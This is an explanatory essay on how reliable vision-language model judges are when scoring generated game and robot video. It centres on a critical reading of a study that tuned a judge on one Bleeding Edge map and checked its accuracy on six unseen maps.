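# How reliable are vision-language judges in unseen environments and on lower-quality rollouts?

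## What is a VLM judge, and what changes when it meets a new environment?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. A VLM judge is a VLM that researchers use to describe a video, score it or decide whether it passes. It receives frames from a video game, a simulator or a robot's camera, along with a question such as "What is the character doing?" or "Did the robot put the cup on the plate?" Researchers use its answer in place of a person's because a single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of recordings, which people review slowly. Developers often test a judge only on footage similar to what they built it with. A judge that does well on that test may still be less accurate on a new game map, with a new robot, or on blurrier video.

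### World models and rollouts

Much of the video that judges assess comes from world models. A world model is a generative model that predicts the next frames of an environment from past frames and actions. Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*, write it as a function:

W: (all earlier frames, all earlier actions) → next frame

*DriftWorld* (2026), which describes a world model for robots, uses a slightly richer definition, in which the model draws a whole block of future frames from a probability distribution. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that people also apply the term to models that predict hidden states and never produce a picture. Only models that produce video matter for judging, because a judge needs something to look at.

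A rollout is the video being judged, either frames that a world model generated or a recording of an agent or robot at work. Hendriksen and colleagues generated their rollouts with WHAM, a publicly available world model of the multiplayer combat game *Bleeding Edge*. They gave WHAM one second of real gameplay, had it generate ten more seconds from a sequence of controller actions, and cut the result into clips of 14 frames. Because nobody played those ten seconds, the controller log records only what the character should do, and the frames are the only evidence of whether it does.

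### From frames to an answer

A typical VLM has three parts. UNIVERSE, the judge that Hendriksen and colleagues tuned on one map of *Bleeding Edge*, is built on PaliGemma 2, whose parts work as follows.

1. The vision encoder takes a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, cuts it into 256 square patches, and turns each patch into a list of 1,152 numbers.
2. The projection layer, a single linear map, converts each list into one of 2,304 numbers, the size that the language part accepts.
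3. The language decoder, a text generator of the same general type as a chatbot, takes the converted patches from every frame, then the question, and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

With eight frames, 2,048 patches come before the first word of the question. The encoder has about 400 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, the projection layer has 2.66 million, and the decoder has most of the rest of the model's roughly three billion. Tuning a judge means adjusting some of these parameters on example clips with known answers. The clips come from the tuning environment, and any environment that doesn't appear in them is called unseen.

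Seen from outside, the judge is also a function:

E: (frames, question) → answer

The frames are only a sample of the video. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a judge that receives one frame per second, and the judge in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) receives ten frames from a whole manipulation attempt, plus final frames from any extra cameras. If a gripper slips and recovers between two sampled frames, the slip does not appear in the input. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 robot "verifiers", defines that term broadly enough to include judges. A verifier maps a context and a candidate behaviour to a score, which can be a yes or no, a number, or a probability distribution.

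### Two jobs

One job of a VLM judge is to test a world model by answering questions about the video the model generates. If the controller input was "evade left", the judge checks whether the character evades left and is still the same character a few seconds later. Hendriksen and colleagues split this into action recognition (naming what the character does) and character recognition (naming which character is shown). Each task uses binary questions ("Is the shown character Gizmo?"), multiple-choice questions with eight actions or thirteen characters to pick from, and open-ended questions.

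The other job is success detection, which tests the agent or robot by judging from an instruction and a recording whether the attempt succeeded. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) treated this as ordinary question answering over images, and tried it on agents in a simulated household, on real robot arms, and on video people filmed from their own point of view. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) list how developers now use the verdict: as the reward that trains a robot, as a filter on training data, as a way to rank competing control programs (policies), or as the trigger for another try. Developers typically treat the verdict as ground truth in all of these roles.

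The jobs overlap when the robot video is generated, as when a team tests a policy inside a world model to save time on the real machine. Wan and colleagues point out that such a rollout needs one judgment of whether the policy succeeded and another of whether the video is faithful. For example, if the world model lets a cup drift onto the plate after the gripper has let go, the task looks done even though the real robot would have failed. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) describes a prompt that warns the judge about this flaw and requests separate answers on whether the robot caused the outcome, whether the task succeeded, and how realistic the physics looks from 1 to 5. The prompt in *WorldArena* (2026) instead has the judge allow for deformed objects and shifted colours while comparing the final frames with a real reference video, so the two judges can both return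 "success" under rather different rules.

### Why older measures do neither job

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is a standard score for video generators. It compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. Software passes every video through a network that was built to recognise human actions, summarises each set of outputs by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

FVD = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

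where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and lower is better. The output is one number for the whole set, so it cannot tell anyone whether the character in a particular clip jumped.

FVD is also a poor guide to motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped a set of real videos in two ways. Warping every frame of a video in the same way gave an FVD of 317.10. Warping each frame differently, and slightly less, produced a flicker that people notice easily, yet FVD improved to 310.52. Using features from a different video network made FVD much more sensitive to flicker, but it still can't judge a single clip. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) found a related problem with FID, the image version. When an image generator ran for more steps, its individual pictures scored better on a model of human preference,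 but FID got worse. Two-thirds of the worsening came from a shift toward simple pictures of a single subject.

CLIPScore does give a verdict on a single image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to rate captions. A model called CLIP turns the image and the caption into two vectors, v and c, and the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

that is, 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero. Nothing in the formula represents time. A jump up and a jump down can contain nearly the same frames in the opposite order, and an average over frames will not separate them. CLIP is weak on relations within a frame as well: *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reports that it generally performs at chance on positional ones. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*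 (2024), which uses "the moon is over the cow" as its example, replaces the similarity score with the probability that a VLM answers "Yes" to a question about the image. That is already most of the way to a judge.

Hendriksen and colleagues tested CLIP on their game questions, giving it a fixed list of labels to choose from. The best of four versions, with eight frames, scored 57.4% on actions and 17.2% on characters. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 35.5% and 17.6%, so CLIP did no better than this baseline on characters. VLMs without tuning also did poorly on these questions, so a judge's advantage over CLIPScore in this game depends on tuning.

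### What shifts in a new environment

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a judge was tuned on and the data it is used on. In the definitions below, x is the input (the frames and the question) and y is the right answer. The distribution p describes how often each combination of x and y occurs in the tuning data, and q describes how often it occurs in use. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines the first two kinds of shift below, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of all three.

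| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example from a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, p(x) | The right answer for a given input, p(y given x) | The new map is snowy and the old one was green. A jump is still a jump. |
| Label shift | The mix of outcomes, p(y) | How each outcome looks, p(x given y) | On the same map, new players ride hoverboards far more often. |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input, p(y given x) | The inputs, p(x) | Reaching a platform used to count as success. A new game mode also requires the player to be carrying a flag. |

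Real changes of environment usually combine these shifts. A new map can bring new scenery, more ledges to jump from, and a new objective. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Lipton and colleagues prove that under pure label shift, a fixed classifier keeps the same error rates for each class of outcome, so rates measured on old data still apply to new data. Covariate shift offers no such guarantee, since the judge may have learned nothing about new scenery such as snow. Under concept shift, a verdict can be wrong even when the judge has described the video perfectly.

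Across these three kinds, change can come from two sources. Environment shift means a different place, character, robot or task. Rollout-quality shift means video that is less sharp, less coherent or less faithful, even if the place is the same. The rollouts that Hendriksen and colleagues used contain both. A small WHAM with 140 million parameters generates only Skygarden, the map on which they tuned the judge, at 128 by 128 pixels. A larger one, with 1.6 billion parameters, generates Skygarden and six other maps at 300 by 180. Comparing the two models on Skygarden changes the quality and keeps the map fixed, while comparing the larger model's Skygarden rollouts with those from its other maps changes the map and keeps the quality roughly fixed. I don't think either comparison fully isolates one source of change, because the two models also differ in size and training, and a single model may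 draw some maps better than others.

The two sources of change often occur together. WorldGym, a robot world model, uses GPT-4o as a judge. Navasardyan and colleagues note that GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was measured at 0.89 against labels for real-robot data, but it was then applied to generated rollouts, which differ in kind from that footage. Video quality can also change a verdict when the task stays the same. *RoboWorld* reports that adding the view from the robot's wrist camera, where generated video has more artefacts, made success judgments worse. If blur is severe enough to hide the evidence, the right answer becomes "cannot tell".

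### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Suppose a judge and a person each pass or fail the same 100 recordings, and the person's verdicts count as correct.

| | Person: success | Person: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 60 | 15 |
| Judge: failure | 5 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, here 80%. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the judge passes, 60 of 65, or 92%. Specificity is the share of true failures that it rejects, 20 of 35, or 57%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, about 75%. A judge that passed every recording here would have 65% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy, which is why Navasardyan and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy for datasets with unequal mixes. Label shift can also lower accuracy. If the next 100 recordings held 35 successes and 65 failures, and the judge kept its sensitivity and specificity,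 its accuracy would fall from 80% to about 69%, but its balanced accuracy would not change.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge passes 75% of the recordings and the person passes 65%. If both passed recordings at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875 of them and both fail 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875, so they would agree on 0.575 by chance. Their observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

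Free-form answers need a finer scale than pass or fail. In the study by Hendriksen and colleagues, people rated each of the judge's answers as correct, partially correct, incorrect or unclear. Strict accuracy is the share of correct answers among those not marked unclear. Graded accuracy also counts each partially correct answer as half a point. With 20 correct, 4 partially correct, 4 incorrect and 2 unclear answers, strict accuracy is 20/28, or 71%, and graded accuracy is 22/28, or 79%. Both measures exclude unclear answers, so very poor video can be left out of the score instead of lowering it.

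The usual measure for numerical scores is mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and a person's. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares a tuned VLM's scores with human scores on more than 5,000 robot videos, using a four-level scale. The judge matched the human score on 87.8% of videos, missed by one level on 11.4% and by two on 0.8%, for a mean absolute error of 0.13 levels. The judge's weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large misses more than small ones, was 0.73.

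Hendriksen and colleagues also report an overall kappa of 0.73, but theirs measures agreement between the two people who rated the judge's answers. Strict and graded accuracy measure how often those answers were right.

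## How is a judge tuned on one environment?

Tuning a judge takes thousands of clips with known answers. A video game can supply them without anyone watching the footage, because the game records which buttons each player pressed and which character they controlled. Hendriksen and colleagues tuned UNIVERSE this way, working with the studio Ninja Theory and using recordings of people playing its game *Bleeding Edge* on the Skygarden map.

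### From game logs to questions

Each recording has a 60-frame-per-second video, a controller log, and a metadata file listing the characters, action types and map. Software turns these into training examples in three steps.

1. It drops corrupted or inactive sessions, lines up the video with the log using the game's own timestamps, and cuts the video into non-overlapping clips of 14 frames.
2. It converts the log and metadata for each clip into a short description of who is on screen and what they do.
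3. It takes the right action and the right character from the description and inserts them into question templates.

The result is 32,453 training clips and 8,113 validation clips, which the researchers keep out of training and use to measure accuracy. Every clip has six question-answer pairs, one for each combination of task and format, or 194,718 training pairs and 48,678 validation pairs in total. A binary question contains either the right label or a wrong one that the software picks at random. The procedure described in the paper produces both versions for every clip, which would make eight pairs, so the researchers presumably keep only one of the two. An open-ended question offers no options, but the expected answer is still one of the multiple-choice labels, word for word.

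The eight action labels are evading forwards, backwards, left or right; jumping to a higher, lower or equal height; and mounting a hoverboard. The three jumps differ only in landing height, so a single mid-jump frame may not be enough to tell them apart.

### What the tuning changes

UNIVERSE receives eight evenly spaced frames from the clip, followed by the question. During training it also receives the right answer, and the software adjusts the model to make that answer more probable. The quantity it minimises, called the loss, is

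L = −Σₜ log P(sₜ given the frames, the question and s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the right answer. Suppose the answer is "jumping up", and the model gives "jumping" a probability of 0.5 and then "up" a probability of 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. If tuning raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16.

The loss depends only on the answer, so the model can reduce the loss by using any visual cue that predicts the answer. If players on Skygarden usually jump down from one ledge, seeing that ledge can help the model as much as seeing the character move, but the ledge would be useless as a cue on another map.

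Tuning changes only the projection layer. Hendriksen and colleagues report that this layer holds 0.07% of the model's parameters, although 2.66 million out of three billion is closer to 0.09%. The layer converts each patch of each frame separately, so any comparison between frames has to happen in the decoder, which tuning does not change. In effect, tuning adjusts the projection layer to convert *Bleeding Edge* footage into a form that the existing decoder can use.

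### Scores with and without tuning

The main measure on real footage is exact match, the share of answers identical to the expected answer. Hendriksen and colleagues also use ROUGE-F1, which gives partial credit for shared word sequences. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of word sequences in the judge's answer that also appear in the expected answer, and R is the share of word sequences in the expected answer that also appear in the judge's.

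The table compares PaliGemma 2 before tuning with the same model after four passes through the final UNIVERSE training mixture. The untuned scores use ROUGE-F1, the more lenient measure, so the real gap is, if anything, larger.

| Score, % | Action, binary | Action, multiple-choice | Action, open-ended | Character, binary | Character, multiple-choice | Character, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
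| Random label | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Most common label | 50 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 50 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| PaliGemma 2, untuned | 47.6 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 48.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PaliGemma 2, tuned | 93.0 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 97.9 |

The untuned model scores close to chance on binary questions and mostly below chance on the others. The below-chance scores are partly due to the wording the questions expect. A model that wasn't trained on *Bleeding Edge* is unlikely to describe a sideways dodge as "evading left", or to identify a character as Buttercup without the list of names. The two-billion-parameter version of VideoLLaMA3, another open VLM, scored only 13.9% on binary action questions, where always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Most of its answers were probably not a plain yes or no. The zero-shot scores (scores without any tuning) therefore understate what these models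 can recognize, and some of the gain from tuning comes from learning the expected vocabulary.

Learning the label vocabulary doesn't explain the whole gain, however. A model that knew the labels but ignored the video could do no better than always choosing the most common label, and the tuned judge scores more than 50 points above that on both tasks. Using a larger model doesn't replace tuning either. A PaliGemma 2 with about ten billion parameters scored 26.9% on multiple-choice action questions and near zero on character names.

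### Why actions need more frames

To find out what the judge learns from motion, Hendriksen and colleagues tuned separate judges for action recognition. Some received the first few frames of the clip, and others received the same number spread evenly across it. These are exact-match scores after one epoch (one pass through the training data).

| Frames | Binary | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
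| First frame only | 84.0% | 61.4% | 61.7% |
| First 2 | 84.4% | 65.5% | 65.4% |
| 2, evenly spaced | 90.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| First 4 | 91.0% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| 3, evenly spaced | 93.6% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| First 8 | 93.9% | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| 8, evenly spaced | 94.6% | 90.7% | 90.3% |

The judge does about as well with two evenly spaced frames as with the first four, and about as well with three evenly spaced frames as with the first eight. It therefore needs frames that show how the action ends. Going from three evenly spaced frames to eight adds less than two points in any format and uses well over twice as many image patches.

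Using more frames raised the judge's accuracy much more than training for longer. With one frame, multiple-choice accuracy was 61.4% after one epoch and 62.9% after ten. With the first eight frames, it reached 88.9% after one epoch.

Surprisingly, one frame is enough for 84% accuracy on binary questions. The randomly chosen wrong labels probably help, since many of them are easy to reject. For example, if the frame shows a hoverboard, a judge can answer "no" to a question about jumping without any information about movement. High binary accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that a judge can recognize motion than equally high multiple-choice accuracy would be.

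Characters are much easier. With a single frame, the judge reached 97.1% accuracy on multiple-choice questions and 97.3% on open-ended ones after an eighth of an epoch (about 4,000 examples). Accuracy on binary questions was 91.6% at that point, varied by several percentage points between runs, and passed 97% only after a fifth of an epoch. Each of the thirteen characters looks the same in every match, so the judge has little to learn beyond matching appearances to names.

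### One judge for six kinds of question

The judges in the frame experiments each handled a single task in a single format. UNIVERSE handles all six combinations of task and format, and the difficulty was finding a training mixture that didn't hurt performance on any of them. Hendriksen and colleagues first set the balance between action and character questions, then the share of open-ended questions, and finally the split between binary and multiple-choice. They settled on 80% action and 20% character questions, with each task made up of 80% open-ended, 15% binary and 5% multiple-choice questions.

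An eighth of an epoch is about 4,000 examples, so a full epoch must contain about 32,453 questions, or one per training clip. This gives the following mixture.

| Questions per epoch | Binary | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 3,894 | 1,298 | 20,770 |
| Character | 974 | 325 | 5,192 |

Small changes to the mixture had large effects. With the three formats in equal shares, increasing the share of action questions from 60% to 80% raised multiple-choice action accuracy from 30.4% to 84.1%, while open-ended accuracy stayed near 31%. Open-ended accuracy rose only when open-ended questions made up more of the mixture. It was about 32% after one epoch at a 40% share, and 85.5% at a 60% share.

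That jump seems to occur because the other formats interfere with open-ended answers unless open-ended questions make up most of the training data, though it isn't clear why they interfere. A shortage of examples cannot explain it. Training for four epochs at the 40% share used about 41,500 open-ended action questions and gave only 34% accuracy, while one epoch at an 80% share used half as many and gave 87%.

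As action questions rose from 20% to 80% of the mixture, accuracy on binary character questions fell from 98.6% to 80.5%, and accuracy on the other two formats fell from about 99% to 89%. The paper nonetheless describes character recognition as stable as the share of action questions rises. Longer training recovered most of the lost accuracy. With the final mixture, accuracy on binary character questions was 59.8% after one epoch, 80.2% after two and 94.2% after four.

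### Knowing the answer but failing the question

Some of the mixtures contained no binary questions. After four epochs, one judge trained on such a mixture named the character correctly in 99.1% of open-ended answers but scored 50.9%, about chance, on binary questions about the same characters, such as whether the character was Gizmo. The same happened with actions, where accuracy was 89.4% on open-ended questions and 50.0% on binary ones.

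In this experiment, learning to name things did not teach the judge to confirm or deny them, which matters for anyone who plans to tune a judge on descriptions and then use it to pass or fail videos. The judge needed many binary examples to learn this. With binary questions at 5% of the mixture, binary character accuracy after four epochs was 71.8%. At 10% it was 86.7%, and at 15% it was 94.2%. By the arithmetic used for the table, those three judges saw roughly 1,300, 2,600 and 3,900 binary character questions. Judges trained only on characters also needed about 4,000 examples to pass 90% on binary questions, so the requirement looks fairly constant.

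### Which parts of the model to tune

Hendriksen and colleagues also tuned the other parts of PaliGemma 2, alone and in combination. They trained each variant on one task and one format at a time. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Part tuned | Action, binary | Action, multiple-choice | Action, open-ended | Character, binary | Character, multiple-choice | Character, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
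| Projection | 84.0 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Vision encoder | 83.7 | 63.4 | 66.0 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Language decoder | 50.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 50.0 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Vision and projection | 73.5 | 61.2 | 64.7 | 60.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Projection and decoder | 74.5 | 13.1 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Vision and decoder | 75.8 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 50.0 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| All three | 74.4 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 50.0 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
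| LoRA | 44.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Tuning the vision encoder gives slightly better results than tuning the projection layer, but it adjusts about 400 million parameters instead of 2.66 million, which is a reasonable argument for tuning the projection layer.

The repeated scores of 13.1% and 50.0% are a sign of collapse. Several variants scored 13.13% on actions, with no variation between runs, probably because they all gave the same answer to every clip. On binary questions, a constant "yes" or "no" scores 50%.

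13.13% is well below the 35.5% that a judge would score by always choosing the most common label. This may be because the decoder picks its answer token by token. If the evading actions together outnumber everything else, a judge that ignores the video will start with "evading" and then add the most common direction, even if another label is more common overall.

Every collapse involved the language decoder, but the cause may be the training settings rather than decoder tuning itself. All the variants shared the same settings, including a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and a rate that suits a layer of 2.66 million parameters may be too high for a decoder of two billion. The decoder-only variant that failed on binary character questions scored 99% on open-ended ones, so it could learn from this data. Tuning can therefore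 fail completely in one question format while it works in another, and a developer has to test every format to notice.

The LoRA results call for a different reading. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W in place and adds a trainable correction to it:

W ← W + (α/r)AB

Here A and B are small matrices, r is the rank that sets their size, and α is a scaling constant, set to 8. Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that LoRA cannot capture the detail their questions require. But the LoRA-tuned model scored almost the same as the untuned model. On action questions with one frame, its ROUGE-F1 scores in the three formats were 44.7%, 9.2% and 12.5%, compared with 44.7%, 9.3% and 12.6% for the untuned model. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 did not change the multiple-choice or open-ended action scores.

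LoRA's exact-match score on multiple-choice action questions was 0.02%, even though weak tuning should be enough to teach a model to answer with one of the eight labels. The corrections seem to have stayed close to zero or never taken effect, perhaps because of the training settings or a software fault. These runs therefore provide little evidence about whether LoRA could produce a good judge.

Hendriksen and colleagues report that UNIVERSE beats all of these variants on actions, but their paper is inconsistent about how the variants were trained. The main text describes them as trained on eight frames, while the appendix describes the same runs as trained on one. The projection-only scores are also identical to those of the one-frame judge in the frame experiments. A fairer comparison is with the projection-only judge that received the first eight frames and trained for four epochs on a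 single format. It scored 95.3%, 90.6% and 90.2% on the three action formats. UNIVERSE scored about two points lower on the first two and half a point lower on the third, which is still a good result for one model that replaces six.

The finished recipe takes little compute to run, but the experiments behind it took Hendriksen and colleagues more than 5,154 GPU-days in total, or about 14 years on a single graphics processor. A team with a different game could start from the published recipe, but it might still have to repeat part of the search because accuracy changed sharply with the mixture.

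### What the validation clips can show

All of these accuracy figures come from real Skygarden footage. The validation clips are new to the judge, but they show the same map, characters and graphics as the training clips. The training set is 80% of the combined 40,566 clips, to the nearest clip, which suggests that the researchers split the data by clip rather than by match. If they did, a validation clip could come from moments before or after a training clip, with the same player, character and background.

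Hendriksen and colleagues also chose their models by validation accuracy, which tends to make the chosen models' scores slightly too high. With more than 8,000 clips that effect is probably small, and the choice of map matters far more. If UNIVERSE had learned to recognise jumps by Skygarden's ledges, its validation scores would not drop, because the validation clips have the same ledges. Only the human study, which used generated video, tests UNIVERSE on other maps.

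## Does the tuned judge stay accurate in environments it has not seen?

On average, UNIVERSE was about as accurate on six unseen maps of *Bleeding Edge* as on Skygarden, the environment it was tuned on. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about actions fell from 98.3% to 84.4%, but gains in the other two question formats offset most of that drop in the average. Hendriksen and colleagues measured accuracy by having people watch clips of generated gameplay and rate UNIVERSE's answers.

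### How the study worked

WHAM-1.6B, the larger of the two WHAM models, generated the clips on seven maps, which the paper labels A (Skygarden) to G. The main text mentions only 30 rollouts per map, but the appendix mentions both 82 and 30. The researchers probably generated 82 rollouts per map, cut them into clips, removed the unsuitable ones and sampled 30 of the rest. It isn't clear whether the 30 clips came from 30 different rollouts.

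The researchers removed clips with no visible character, a character standing still, a badly obstructed view or more than four characters, as well as clips from uninformative early moments. *Bleeding Edge* is a four-against-four game, so a large fight can easily exceed the character limit. The scores therefore apply to fairly clean clips, and a developer who runs the judge on unfiltered rollouts should expect lower ones. Filtering may also make the maps look more alike, because a cluttered map loses more of its difficult clips. The paper doesn't report how many clips they removed from each map.

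UNIVERSE answered six questions about each clip, for a total of 180 answers per map and 1,260 across the seven maps. The researchers sampled each answer five times and kept the most frequent one. However, they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the five samples should be identical and the vote probably changed nothing.

Two people independently rated each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or unclear. They could consult written definitions of the actions and 20 example videos. If they disagreed, or if either chose "unclear", a third, more experienced person (the adjudicator) gave the final rating. The accuracy figures use these final ratings.

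The paper's totals don't quite match this procedure. The study covered 1,440 answers, including those for rollouts from the smaller WHAM, and the paper reports 4,320 ratings, or three per answer. If the adjudicator rated only disputed and unclear answers, the total should be between 2,880 and 4,320.

The paper also lists 28 to 30 "valid QA pairs" for each WHAM-1.6B map, although each map has 180 QA pairs in total. The figure may count only the clips on which neither rater marked an answer unclear. Nearly all the accuracy percentages correspond to whole or half points out of 30, which suggests that the adjudicator resolved every unclear case on these maps and that the scores include every answer.

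### Accuracy on each map

The table shows graded accuracy, which gives half a point for a partially correct answer. The averages for each map and across maps B to G are calculated from the paper's scores for each format.

| Map | Action, binary | Action, multiple-choice | Action, open-ended | Action, average | Character, binary | Character, multiple-choice | Character, open-ended | Character, average |
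|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Skygarden) | 98.3 | 51.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| B | 96.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 73.9 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| C | 96.7 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 99.9 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| D | 93.3 | 43.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| E | 80.0 | 76.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| F | 71.7 | 56.7 | 75.0 | 67.8 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.6 |
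| G | 68.3 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 66.1 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Mean of B to G | 84.4 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Each map has 30 clips, so one answer changes a score by 3.3 percentage points and small differences between cells mean little. The scores of 99.8 and 99.9 presumably mean 30 correct answers out of 30, since one wrong answer would give 96.7.

In every format, UNIVERSE recognised characters at least as accurately on each unseen map as on Skygarden. The characters look the same on every map, and the results suggest that UNIVERSE recognises them without help from the background. The results don't show that new maps make recognition easier, because Skygarden's lower average comes largely from five wrong multiple-choice answers, which a few difficult clips could explain.

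Action recognition averaged 75.0% on Skygarden and 73.5% on the unseen maps. Most of this small gap comes from the half points. Under strict accuracy, the averages are 72.2% and 72.0%.

These averages are some evidence that UNIVERSE had not learned to recognise actions from Skygarden's scenery, such as its ledges. Open-ended accuracy rose slightly, from 75.0% to 77.8%. The paper doesn't report separate scores for jumps, evasions and hoverboards, which would make the evidence stronger. It also doesn't report the mix of actions on each map, so an easier mix on the new maps could have hidden some loss of accuracy.

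### The fall on yes-or-no questions

From Skygarden to the unseen maps, accuracy fell by 13.9 points on binary action questions but rose by 6.7 points on multiple-choice questions and 2.8 on open-ended ones. Average accuracy across the three formats therefore fell by only 1.5 points.

That average would mislead anyone who uses the judge to pass or fail clips, because that depends on the binary format. On Skygarden, UNIVERSE answered 29 of the 30 binary action questions correctly and one partially correctly. Accuracy barely fell on maps B, C and D, where it answered 86 of 90 correctly, but on E, F and G it answered only 64 of 90 correctly.

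Poor recognition of the action doesn't fully explain the fall. On map E, UNIVERSE named the action correctly in 28 of 30 clips but gave a fully correct yes-or-no answer in only 23. So in at least five clips, it named the action correctly but didn't give a fully correct answer when asked to confirm or deny it. This gap was wider for the judges tuned without any binary questions.

Another possible cause is a change in the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". The paper doesn't report that share for any map, or how often UNIVERSE answered "yes". The validation set seems to have been evenly balanced, since judges that gave the same answer to every question scored exactly 50% on it. In the human study, however, each clip had only one binary question per task. The one example shown in the paper asks whether the character is mounting a hoverboard and whether the character is Gizmo, and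 UNIVERSE correctly answers "yes" to both.

The missing balance of "yes" and "no" answers could matter a great deal. A judge that correctly answers 97% of the questions whose right answer is "yes" but only 40% of those whose right answer is "no" would score 97% on a map with only "yes" questions and 68.5% on a map with an even split. Those scores are close to UNIVERSE's results on maps A and G, even though this hypothetical judge is equally able on both maps. UNIVERSE scored 93.0% on binary action questions about real Skygarden footage, so balance could explain the whole difference only if UNIVERSE were much worse at saying "no" on generated video. Without the balance, nobody can calculate UNIVERSE's sensitivity or specificity, or rule out this explanation.

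The raters marked five yes-or-no action answers as partially correct (one on A, two on E, and one each on F and G). It isn't clear how a "yes" can be partially correct unless the clip shows an action that only roughly fits the question.

### A low starting point

Similar scores on old and new maps are less reassuring if the judge already did poorly on the old one. UNIVERSE averaged 90.5% across the three action formats on real Skygarden footage, but its strict average on generated footage of the same map was 72.2%, about 18 points lower. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the right answer for real footage comes from the game's log, while people in the human study decided it by watching the clip. The gap is still far larger than the average difference between maps.

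Multiple-choice questions account for most of that loss. Multiple-choice accuracy on actions fell from 88.9% on real footage to 46.7% on generated footage of the same map, while open-ended accuracy fell from 89.6% to 73.3% and binary accuracy rose slightly.

UNIVERSE also did worse with a list of options than without one on all seven maps, at least by graded accuracy. On Skygarden, it named the right action in at least eight clips when asked openly but not when the question listed the eight possible actions. The raters probably applied the same standard to both formats, because UNIVERSE learned to answer with the same labels in each. Multiple-choice questions made up only 5% of the tuning mixture, which may have made its multiple-choice answers less reliable when the video changed. That small share can't fully explain the failure, since the same mixture produced 88.9% on real footage.

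The rise on unseen maps is also limited evidence of accuracy, because the multiple-choice scores are still low. The judge's score rose from 51.7% to 58.3%, so it still got about two in five questions wrong. On map D it scored 43.3%, not far above the 35.5% it would have scored on the validation clips by always choosing the most common action. The equivalent baseline for the human-study clips is unknown.

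### What the raters saw

The raters were some of the paper's authors. Hendriksen and colleagues argue that the task needs people who know the game, which is reasonable, since a newcomer would struggle to tell a sideways evasion from ordinary movement. But the raters had a stake in the result, and every slide showed them UNIVERSE's answer alongside the clip and the question.

Seeing the judge's answer first can make a rater more likely to accept it. If a blurry clip could show a jump up or a jump on level ground, the answer "jumping up" draws attention to whatever supports it. The instructions also favor the judge, because they tell raters to mark an answer correct if it matches any plausible interpretation of the clip, though this is a fair rule for ambiguous video. The effect is likely to be strongest on maps where the clips are hardest to read, so it could hide part of a real decline in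 accuracy. Asking the raters to write down their own answers before seeing UNIVERSE's would have avoided the problem.

Some of the definitions are broad, too. The instructions define "evading forwards" as "Moves forwards", and "mounting hoverboard" includes a character who is already riding one. A rater who took the first definition literally could accept "evading forwards" for a character who is just running. The study doesn't show how often this happened.

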